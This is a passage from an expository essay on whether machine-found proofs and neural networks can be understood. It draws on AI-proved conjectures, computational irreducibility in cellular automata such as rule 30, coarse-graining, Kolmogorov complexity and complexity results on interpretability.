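Proofs that everyone accepts can also differ in how much they explain. Avigad illustrates this with an observation by Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2², and so is their product: 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens. School algebra proves it by rearranging terms:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and confirm that they agree, but why such an identity should exist remains mysterious. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Call a² + b² the norm of a + bi. A short calculation shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is the norm of some a + bi, so the product of two such sums is also a sum of two squares. For example, 5 and 13 are the norms of 2 + i and 3 + 2i, whose product is 4 + 7i, so 5 × 13 = 4² + 7².

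The second proof also helps answer questions beyond the theorem itself. Diophantus noticed that 65 is also 8² + 1². We can find this second pair by multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i, which has the same norm as 3 + 2i, to get 8 − i. Avigad counts being able to answer such questions as part of understanding a proof, along with being able to discover it and others like it. By that measure, someone who has checked every step of Wolfram's proof understands very little of it.

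Avigad takes his view of the aim of mathematics from William Thurston, a leading geometer, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. Thurston thought people quarrelled over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand a proof, and that doubts about the theorem's truth had little to do with it. He compared them with new computer owners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list.

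Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. They call a proof formally correct if someone can translate it into a system of fixed rules of the kind a machine can check. Many philosophers disagree with them and hold that formal correctness is what makes a proof good.

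Weatherall and Wolfson give two reasons why correctness is not sufficient. A program can produce correct proofs of statements that no mathematician cares about, and a proof should show why a statement is true by connecting it with things people already understand. They conclude that a proof no human mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. This would make Wolfram's proof worthless to mathematicians as a proof, which seems too harsh, because people know from it that the search for the simplest axiom is over. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves allow that just knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable when other results depend on it.

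Weatherall and Wolfson's case that correctness is not necessary rests partly on history. Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper so full of errors that he wrote five supplements to it. One of his false claims, about shapes that share certain properties with a three-dimensional sphere, led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture. Later work on that conjecture earned several Fields Medals. A wrong argument can therefore teach people a great deal, but this one did so because mathematicians, starting with Poincaré, found out that it was wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that justifying a theorem ultimately takes a correct argument, and they see the value in the whole process of proposing, checking and repairing proofs. Avigad could agree with most of this, since he treats formal proof as the standard of correctness and understanding as the goal, and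 sees no conflict between them.

A thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, which Weatherall and Wolfson retell, makes the disagreement clearer. In it, an oracle can correctly answer whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs, but an engineer would be delighted to have it.

Most people who rely on a theorem are in the engineer's position. If a proof shows that nobody can spend a unit of some cryptocurrency twice, its owners need the result to be right but don't need to understand why it holds. Wolfram says that for many purposes it matters only that his own theorem is true, and that mathematicians could add such black-box theorems to their assumptions, much as they already assume the unproved Riemann hypothesis in some of their work. He expects that this would hardly harm applications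 but would make doing mathematics feel much less human.

This reply depends on the checking being reliable. Yu and Jia point out that a bug in Coq, a widely used proof checker, briefly let it certify false theorems in the early 2010s, and that a fault in Intel's Pentium chip corrupted arithmetic in 1994. Running a second, independently written checker greatly reduces that danger. But no checker can test whether the formal statement it is given matches what people meant, so someone has to read and understand at least the statement.

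### What mathematicians learned from AI proofs

These questions became practical once AI systems began to prove open conjectures. In a modest early case, the company Harmonic announced in November 2025 that its model Aristotle had solved one of the more than 1,000 problems left by Paul Erdős. The model took about six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, found the proof surprisingly simple and said that the model had solved the easier of two versions. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Specialists had overlooked this for years. They understood the proof easily and learned from it mainly that the problem as stated had been easy.

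On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, and described the collection in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. At one manuscript every working day, a mathematician would need almost three years to read them all. Until somebody reads them, nobody will understand the proofs, and only the results checked in Lean will come with assurance that they are correct.

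The best-documented case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008. It concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, measured by how many times each has to look at its input. Known examples of such a speed-up exploit a special pattern in the input. The conjecture implies that on random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern, the advantage is never exponential. As Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* explains, Aaronson and Ambainis turned this into the statement that if the value of a low-degree polynomial varies enough, at least one of its variables must have a large influence on it. An ordinary computer could then look at the influential variables first and soon estimate the answer well.

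On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof. PSI researcher David Turturean had built a system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system had a complete proof on the third day. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems, but human readers still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the published conjecture. One theorem relied on other people's result that nobody had translated into Lean, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. AI models had written the statements, the Lean code and the first draft of the paper. Turturean revised the paper and took responsibility for its correctness.

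At first, the only expert praise came through PSI, which is a reason for caution. Reports over the following days included the views of people outside the company. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it. He noted that it had been formalised in Lean and that leading researchers had explained the result. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, therefore accepts the proof partly on the word of others, as Strevens's student accepts Kepler's laws from her teacher.

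Other specialists learned more from the proof. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan at Stanford had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. 72news.ru (2026), relaying New Scientist, reports that they expanded the new proof and explained it in detail. They said it combines known ideas in a new and more complicated way. Shachar Lovett, whose earlier work the proof builds on, said it gives mathematicians techniques they can adopt, though he thought its practical effect on real quantum machines was still unclear. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem only rules out one route to quantum speed-ups, which had already looked unlikely.

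Lovett's comment is important to the debate about proof because Thurston and Avigad want proofs to give people techniques they can use on other problems, and a proof found by a machine did so here. A machine-found proof therefore isn't necessarily opaque. This proof was probably easier to understand than Wolfram's because the Anthropic model combined ideas that mathematicians had already published. Its key step was a new inequality that rests on a particular way of pairing up inputs, and specialists could recognise the ideas and work out how they fitted together. Wolfram's program had only an equation and rules for rewriting it, and nearly all of its lemmas were strange even to experts. But one well-explained proof is weak evidence about the hundreds that nobody has yet explained, and AI systems may also find correct arguments that use few familiar ideas.

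Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, expects physicists will soon face computer-generated solutions they can no longer understand. 72news.ru reports that he finds this completely unacceptable, because the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes for tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces, and thinks neural networks might do this themselves. Four people who already knew the subject explained the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

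## When no shortcut exists: computational irreducibility

Wolfram's argument that some systems will stay beyond human understanding rests mostly on computational irreducibility, which he suspects is present in his logic proof. A process is irreducible if no method can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. We can illustrate this by comparing an automaton that has a shortcut with one for which nobody has found any.

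### Rule 90 and rule 30

In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the cell's new value is left XOR right, where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Rule 30's formula looks similar, with left XOR (centre OR right) as the new value. Both patterns below start from a single black cell.

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
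| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |
| 6 | 1000100010001 | 1100100001001 |
| 7 | 101010101010101 | 110111100111111 |

Computing row 1,000 of rule 90 step by step from a single black cell means colouring about a million cells, but we can skip most of that work. After two steps, a cell equals (the cell two places to the left XOR itself) XOR (itself XOR the cell two places to the right). The cell's own old colour appears twice and cancels, so two steps of rule 90 are the same rule applied to cells two places away. Likewise, four steps are the rule applied at a distance of four, and so on for every power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps of these lengths replace the thousand steps. Each jump turns every black cell into two, one on either side, and with these distances no two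 land in the same place. Row 1,000 therefore has 2⁶ = 64 black cells.

The same pattern appears in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it and is therefore odd when exactly one of those two is odd. If we colour the odd numbers black and leave a white cell between neighbouring numbers, we get the rule 90 pattern. To count the black cells in any row, we write the row number in binary and raise 2 to the number of 1s. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, which has six 1s, so row 1,000 has 2^6 = 64 black cells.

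The OR in rule 30 prevents this cancellation. A cell's value after two steps depends on five cells, and after four steps on nine, and nobody knows a compact formula for long jumps. A table for a jump of 1,000 steps would need 2²⁰⁰¹ entries, one for every possible pattern of 2,001 cells.

Parts of rule 30's pattern are still easy to predict. Wolfram calls such parts of an irreducible process "pockets of reducibility". We saw earlier that the rows begin black, black, white. The fourth cell reverses its colour at every step, and continuing the argument shows that from row 3 on, every odd row begins 110111 and every even row begins 110010. So we know the first six cells of row one million are 110010. But the known methods for finding the middle cell of that row essentially run the automaton.

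### What mathematicians have proved

Wolfram's definition is informal, and Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to make it exact in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They point out that requiring a program to pass through every earlier row is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one. Wolfram also claims that any method has to follow roughly the same path as the automaton, so a definition based on speed alone wouldn't quite capture what he meant.

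They therefore say that a program follows the path if, as it runs, it writes down data from which a fixed second program can recover each row in order. The time the second program takes must become negligible compared with the average time the most efficient simulation spends on a row. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row n for all n follows the path. The program must work for all n because, for any single row, there is a program that simply prints the answer.

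From this definition they prove that no program can reach row n of an irreducible automaton faster than an efficient simulation, apart from a constant factor. Any program that computes every row writes the recoverable data as it runs, so we can insert the second program to print each row in turn. This adds negligible time and turns the original program into an ordinary simulation. Since no simulation is faster than the most efficient one, the original program can't be faster either.

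Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates for irreducibility, including rule 30, rule 110, the powers of two in decimal notation and the sequence of primes, but do not prove that any particular automaton is irreducible. The last two candidates show how easily people can overlook a shortcut. Repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in nine squarings and five doublings, and with fast multiplication it is faster than listing the powers one by one when the exponent is large. Number theorists can also count primes without listing them, so they can find the nth prime while skipping most of the earlier ones.

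More is known about rule 110, in which a cell turns black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless the cell and both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether a given event will ever happen in the pattern. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

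Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting rule 110 is as hard as any problem that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. If many processors working in parallel could predict it dramatically faster than step-by-step simulation, they could speed up all those other problems just as much, which most computer scientists doubt. The result doesn't rule out smaller savings like the one for rule 90, where Zwirn and Delahaye note that a simulation takes about n² steps and a direct calculation about n.

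Writers disagree about whether rule 110 has been shown to be irreducible. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call it the only one of the 256 two-colour, nearest-neighbour automata proven irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list it as an open case. They disagree because they define irreducibility differently. Israeli and Goldenfeld infer it from universality, whereas Zwirn and Delahaye ask how fast one can reach row n from a single black cell. Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal relies on starting rows designed to encode a program, and a single black cell may never lead to anything as hard to compute.

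### From irreducibility to the limits of understanding

Wolfram expects many more systems to be irreducible than anyone has proved, based on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. This is the hypothesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. A person or an AI predicting a system is also computing, so Wolfram argues that a predictor no more sophisticated than the system can't expect to systematically find the outcome in fewer steps than the system takes. To do that, he writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), people would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system.

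He does not lay out his argument about understanding in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. To understand a system, people must be able to reason ahead of it.
2. Nobody can reason ahead of most systems with rich behaviour, because no computation outruns them.
3. People therefore cannot understand most such systems, except in pockets.

Zwirn and Delahaye write that if the process that leads from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, we could not understand consciousness, because understanding means predicting the outcome or at least anticipating it intuitively. Their argument is about long-running processes, so it may not apply to a neural network that stops after a fixed number of layers and is hard to follow mainly because of its size.

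### Understanding what one cannot predict

People understand the earlier program that adds up ten billion numbers, but there is no substantial shortcut to the total, because finding it requires every number. So if "reason ahead" means predicting the exact result, this program is a counterexample to the first step.

People can also understand why something is unpredictable. Zwirn and Delahaye distinguish chaotic systems, which nobody can forecast far ahead without knowing their starting state to infinite precision, from systems that take too long to compute. The weather is chaotic, and a meteorologist who knows how small errors grow can explain why forecasts are reliable for tomorrow but not for next month. In rule 110, several kinds of "particles" move across a regular background and collide, and these collisions make universal computation possible. Someone who has followed Cook's proof of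 this knows why no general method of prediction exists, but still can't say what an arbitrary starting row will lead to.

No such explanation is available for rule 30. We know its starting row exactly, so imprecise measurement isn't what keeps us from predicting its later rows. Nobody has found a shortcut or proved that one is impossible.

Wolfram can fairly reply that he asks only for high-level reasoning, not exact prediction. People can reason this way about the adding program. They know that doubling every number doubles the total and that changing the order makes no difference. On this reading, the first step is reasonable and fits de Regt's test of recognising consequences without exact calculation. But it makes the rest of the argument harder, because Wolfram would have to show that the general questions people ask about the system are irreducible, as well as its exact outcome.

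### How good the evidence for irreducibility is

The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a hypothesis, and Wolfram supports it mostly with experiments. Since the early 1980s he has run very large numbers of simple programs and kept finding complicated behaviour. A few of them have turned out to be universal, including rule 110 and a Turing machine with two states and three colours, whose universality was proved in 2007. But looking complicated is not the same as being universal, and no proof connects the two.

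The principle is also hard to refute. If somebody found a complicated-looking process that was less sophisticated than a universal computer, a defender could call it one of the exceptions that "almost all" permits, or say that it was obviously simple. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed such exceptions, problems that no algorithm can solve but that are strictly easier than predicting a universal machine. They show that it is logically possible for a process to be neither simple nor as sophisticated as a universal computer. But their constructions are contrived, so the principle may still hold for the systems people usually meet.

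Even if the principle is true, irreducibility does not follow immediately, because two machines that can compute the same things may take very different times. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tape, needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the string's length if it has one tape, but proportional to the length itself if it has two. For a thousand letters, that is roughly a million steps compared with a thousand. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also mentions work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how one represents it.

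Theoretical computer science provides a more secure argument for some irreducibility. According to the time hierarchy theorem, a machine given sufficiently more time can solve problems it could not solve before. For instance, some problems take more than n² steps for inputs of length n, however the machine is programmed. The theorem therefore rules out greatly speeding up a universal machine on every input, because that would speed up every program it runs, including programs for these problems. Some computations therefore have no large shortcut, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the middle column of rule 30 is one of them.

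Wolfram himself treats this as an open problem. In 2019 he offered prizes for answers to three questions about that column, including whether finding its nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Even a proof that it does would not show that one has to run the whole automaton, since colouring the triangle of cells above the nth one takes work proportional to n².

In 2024 Wolfram reported a different kind of evidence, from training a neural network to predict an automaton's behaviour. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the top half of a pattern, it had to predict the rest. It got the simple regions right but the complicated ones only vaguely right, and more training helped but came nowhere near correcting the errors. A network also failed in a similar experiment with three bodies moving under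 gravity, which he counts as further evidence of irreducibility.

This evidence is weak. A network can fail because no shortcut exists or because its design and training were unsuited to finding one, and we can't tell from these experiments which happened. The first network's loss fell suddenly a few times during training, and Wolfram allows that more such drops might have followed. He also says he would not be surprised if future engineering dramatically improved the experiments that went badly, and that this might change his conclusions. The failure of many capable people to find a formula for rule 30 is better evidence, but they too could have missed one that exists.

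### Simpler rules at a larger scale

Even if the exact behaviour of most rich systems is irreducible, people may still be able to predict the features they care about. Physicists, for example, can calculate the pressure and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether similar predictions are possible for Wolfram's automata.

They used a method called coarse-graining. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a projection, which assigns each possible block a single colour. They then looked for a new rule that treats each block as one large cell. For any starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then projecting must give exactly the same result as projecting first and running the new rule for one step.

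Rule 146 shows how this can succeed. A cell turns black if it is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black, or if all three cells are black. From most starting rows the pattern looks random. But we can divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are. Working through the cases shows that three neighbouring cells can all turn black only if the five cells above them were black. Those five need seven black cells in the row before, and those seven need nine. So a block is black after three steps only if the block and both its neighbours were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest automata, in which black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

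But the new rule leaves out most of what happens in rule 146. If we start from a random row with half its cells black, a block is still black after six steps only if fifteen neighbouring cells were all black at the start, which is true of about one block in 33,000. The large-scale picture is almost entirely white by then, while the original continues to look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, distinguish between discarding irrelevant details, which have no lasting effect, and discarding relevant ones. Rule 128 comes from discarding relevant details. If we replace a block in rule 146 that is not entirely black with a different block that is also not entirely black, the large-scale picture stays the same, but the difference can spread without limit in the original.

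In all, they found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 automata. The results vary a great deal in how much they tell us:

| Original automaton | What the larger-scale rule describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | Long black runs, which shrink steadily | The random-looking pattern |
| Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams | The positions of individual cars within each pair of cells |
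| Rule 110 | The block 01010, which can occur only in the starting row | Everything else |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton, with 14 colours | Three kinds of structure that persist unchanged | The more complicated behaviour |

Rule 184 is the best example for an optimist, although it was never one of the hard cases. Each black cell represents a car that moves one place to the right when the next cell is free. If we group the cells in pairs and record only whether each pair holds no cars, one car or two, we get a rule for traffic jams, which are what most people would want to know about.

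Rule 110 is a hard case, but its coarse-graining shows only that a certain block of five cells never reappears, which Israeli and Goldenfeld concede may seem trivial. They also tried discarding only irrelevant details of rule 110. With blocks of 12 cells, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, so the automaton takes somewhat less computation to run but does not become predictable. The Albert and Culik automaton is more interesting, because it is universal and still has a large-scale rule that describes something lasting, namely that every cell keeps its colour. However, its designers had left part of its table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the table in a way that made this large-scale rule possible.

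They could not coarse-grain the remaining 16 automata, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white exchanged. Wolfram classes rule 154 as simple, so the failure does not correspond exactly to complexity.

Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. For blocks of seven cells there are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign two colours, too many to try one at a time. Their program builds each assignment gradually and abandons it at the first contradiction, which let them cover every case on a laptop. They looked for two-colour rules at the larger scale and found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for those 16 automata. They know of no method for proving that an automaton has no coarse-graining at any block size, so it remains unknown whether rule 30 has one.

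Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that these failures were due to limited computing power. They tested thousands of randomly chosen automata for blocks of cells that can no longer appear after some point. The share of automata with at least one such block approached 100 percent as the block size increased. Any automaton with such a block can be coarse-grained in the same way as rule 110, and they conjectured that almost all automata can be coarse-grained in some way at a large enough scale.

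This gives little reason to expect a coarse-graining of rule 30, because no block ever becomes impossible under that rule. We can find a row that leads to any pattern by choosing the two rightmost cells freely and working leftwards, setting each further cell to the desired colour XOR (centre OR right). We can repeat this to go back as many steps as we want. Any coarse-graining of rule 30 would therefore have to be less trivial.

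### Pockets that never cover everything

Wolfram does not regard results like these as a refutation. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he writes that an irreducible system always contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, and that science is possible because people work inside them. But a pocket almost never covers the whole system, so there will always be surprises outside it. For example, rule 128 perfectly predicts the black runs in rule 146 but doesn't help predict anything else about it.

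This reply makes his conclusion easier to defend by weakening it. The claim that nobody will understand everything about a rich system is much weaker than the claim that the system is not explainable, and it is true of many things people regard as well understood, including gases. The claim that there are infinitely many pockets is not very reassuring either, because it would be true even if the pockets were only endless facts about which blocks never reappear in rule 110. Wolfram acknowledges that it isn't clear at the outset how significant the pockets will be for things people care about, and he thinks many will match no concept people have yet formed.

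People have some choice about which pockets to look for. Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several coarse-grainings of the same automaton, each describing a different aspect of it. They agree with Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore that a large-scale description is partly subjective and partly dictated by the system. The automaton's rule determines which coarse-grainings work, and people choose among them according to their interests.

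Knowing that a system is computationally irreducible therefore doesn't tell us in advance whether a particular question about it has a manageable answer, so somebody has to look for one. In Wolfram's example, neural networks have predicted proteins' shapes well, perhaps partly because biologists want a protein's general shape and recognisable parts rather than the position of every atom. Weather forecasters have less freedom to choose their questions. If predicting whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't fall within a pocket of reducibility, Wolfram says, they can only run the full computation, which may take impractically long.

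## How short an accurate explanation can be

A trained neural network is hard to understand for almost the opposite reason to rule 30. Rule 30 has only eight entries, but it is hard to understand because it runs for many steps. A large language model passes through only about a hundred layers to produce each piece of a word, but its rule is a list of billions of weights or more. Reading a trillion weights at one per second, without stopping, would take about 31,700 years. Anyone who understands such a network must therefore understand something much shorter than the list, and mathematicians know a little about how short an accurate description can be.

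### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is very low for a rule 30 pattern of a million cells, because a short program prints the pattern and running time doesn't count. Switching programming languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate one language into another.

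Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that saves at least ten bits is at most n − 10 bits long. There is one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, for a total of 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 512 strings can be shortened by ten bits or more.

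We can't use this argument to tell whether a particular string is one of the exceptions, and no program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string whose complexity is more than a million bits, and print that string. The short program would then describe the string in far less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can show that a string is compressible by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. For example, someone who saw only the middle column of rule 30 might never guess that such a short rule produces it.

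### A theorem about simpler explanations

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to explanations of AI systems, treating a system as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

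The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program that computes f, which is impossible. The theorem therefore adds little to the definition of "shortest", and it guarantees only that g is wrong on at least one input.

It may hardly matter if an explanation is wrong about one input, or even a thousand. Suppose a system classifies whole numbers below a billion as even or odd, but gets a thousand randomly chosen numbers wrong. An exact description takes more than 20,000 bits, nearly all to list the exceptions. "It checks whether the number is even" is far shorter and is right for all but one number in a million.

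Rao also tries to prove that some systems have no short explanation that is even roughly right. The example is a function of n yes-or-no inputs, with each of its 2ⁿ answers chosen by a coin toss. According to the theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated, because an explanation could store three quarters of the table and give the more common answer among the remaining inputs for all of them, which would make it wrong on at most an eighth of all inputs. The proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18 percent of the table, so a random function almost certainly has no short explanation that is roughly right.

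But trained networks don't compute random functions. If a classifier's answers didn't depend on patterns in the pictures, it would label new pictures correctly only by chance. Good classifiers do far better, so they must have picked up regularities, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Engineers also routinely compress trained networks, for example by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, often with little loss of accuracy.

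However, something compressible can still be very long. A good compression program reduces the text of an encyclopedia to less than a fifth of its length, but the encyclopedia still contains more facts than anyone could learn. A description of a trillion weights that used only a thousandth as many numbers would take almost 32 years to read at one number per second.

An explanation can be shorter if it only has to be right for inputs that occur. Rao gives the example of inputs with 1,000 dimensions that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. If we divide the range of each of the 1,000 numbers into ten parts and store one output for each combination, we need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Covering only the surface takes about 10¹⁰, which is still too many for anyone to learn. An explanation that covers only inputs very similar to a given one can be a single number. For example, an applicant could be told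 that applications almost identical to theirs score about 0.7, which may be accurate but doesn't help them much.

Rao also takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least cognitive effort needed to understand a function. Rule 30 counts against this, as it did against Wilkenfeld's account. The measure also does not require an explanation to be faithful, so any short function that imitates the system qualifies as one.

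### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites Rao's theorem and argues for a stronger conclusion. The argument compares language models with expert systems, the collections of if-then rules that engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing specialists. It has five steps:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
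2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Any such set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

The weakest premise is that any set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system. The rules that engineers managed to get from specialists for expert systems were not good enough. This is evidence for Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, but it doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be as weak. Early chess programs played badly using rules that people had written, but Deep Blue also relied largely on such rules when it beat the world champion in 1997.

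In one sense, a complete set of rules for a language model already exists. Anyone with the weights could print the whole calculation as a list of multiplications and additions, each of which a person can read. The list would be exactly as capable as the model. Cheng could fairly object that nobody could read all of it, so it shouldn't count as human-readable. But then the obstacle is length, and we can't infer from the failure of expert systems how short a better set of rules could be.

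Cheng denies that length is the problem. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, the cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, all of which continuously affect one another. Cheng concludes that no number of separate rules could capture this skill. But people often use equations to describe such quantities. Biologists use two to describe how the numbers of predators and prey depend on each other. And a language model runs on digital hardware, with each weight stored in a limited number of bits, so everything it uses is already written down.

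Even if no readable set of rules could cover everything a model does, one might still cover its valuable abilities. For example, researchers might fully explain how a model does long division but never find out why it prefers one synonym to another.

Cheng also argues that AI systems could not do the explaining for us. In Cheng's view, a model could not fully explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can establish about itself, and if a larger model explained it, somebody would then have to explain the larger model. But Gödel's theorem is about what formal systems can prove, and it doesn't prevent a program from printing its own complete code, which some programs do. People could also test the larger model's explanation against the smaller model's behaviour without understanding how the larger one found it.

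Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful, especially for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots. Many researchers who study the insides of networks would be satisfied with that, so in practice they disagree with Cheng less than the paper's title suggests.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computing. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might receive any of these explanations:

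- The program would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas.
- The program rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it.
- The program accepts only 1 in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find such explanations for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams, which generalize decision trees; perceptrons, which add up their weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold; and neural networks with several layers. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means the computing time of every known method grows much faster than that in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this.

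| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many inputs that share these facts would the model accept? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

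For a perceptron, we can find the smallest change by ranking the inputs by how much each contributes to the decision, then changing them one by one from the top. This doesn't work for networks, because the effect of one change can depend on another. In the two-unit network described earlier, switching either input between 0 and 1 reverses the output, but switching both leaves it unchanged. Without a ranking, we might have to try combinations, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten pixels from a picture 28 pixels square.

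These results fit the common view that networks are harder to interpret than trees or weighted sums. But finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is hard even for decision trees, which people usually find easy to follow. Barceló and colleagues say they don't regard their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

Other researchers look for circuits inside a network, hoping that a small group of connected parts is responsible for each ability. A network of only 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding a system through its circuits remains computationally hard even if researchers overcome many other obstacles, and that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. In practice researchers use heuristics, methods that often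 work but aren't guaranteed to. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, point out that researchers have been developing these methods without knowing how hard the underlying problems are.

If computer scientists are right about hard problems, worst-case results like those in the table mean that every fast method will fail on some networks, though not necessarily on the networks people train. In their proofs, Barceló and colleagues construct networks whose weights encode puzzles already known to be hard, and ordinary training may rarely produce such networks. Computers often solve large examples of problems that are hard in the worst case. The 200-terabyte proof about a² + b² = c² came from a program for one such problem, deciding whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true.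 But nobody has proved that trained networks are among the easy cases.

How hard an explanation is to find also differs from how hard it is to check. If the journal tells an author that the paper would have been accepted with two fewer formulas, the author can check this by deleting two and running the program again. Checking that the program rejects every long paper in small type might require considering every paper anyone could write.

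### Leaving things out

Scientists do not require explanations to be right about everything. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they contribute to understanding by drawing attention to features that matter. Strevens, as we saw, would say that they express truths about which factors make no difference to the outcome. On either view, people can learn a lot from an explanation that Rao's theorem implies must be wrong somewhere.

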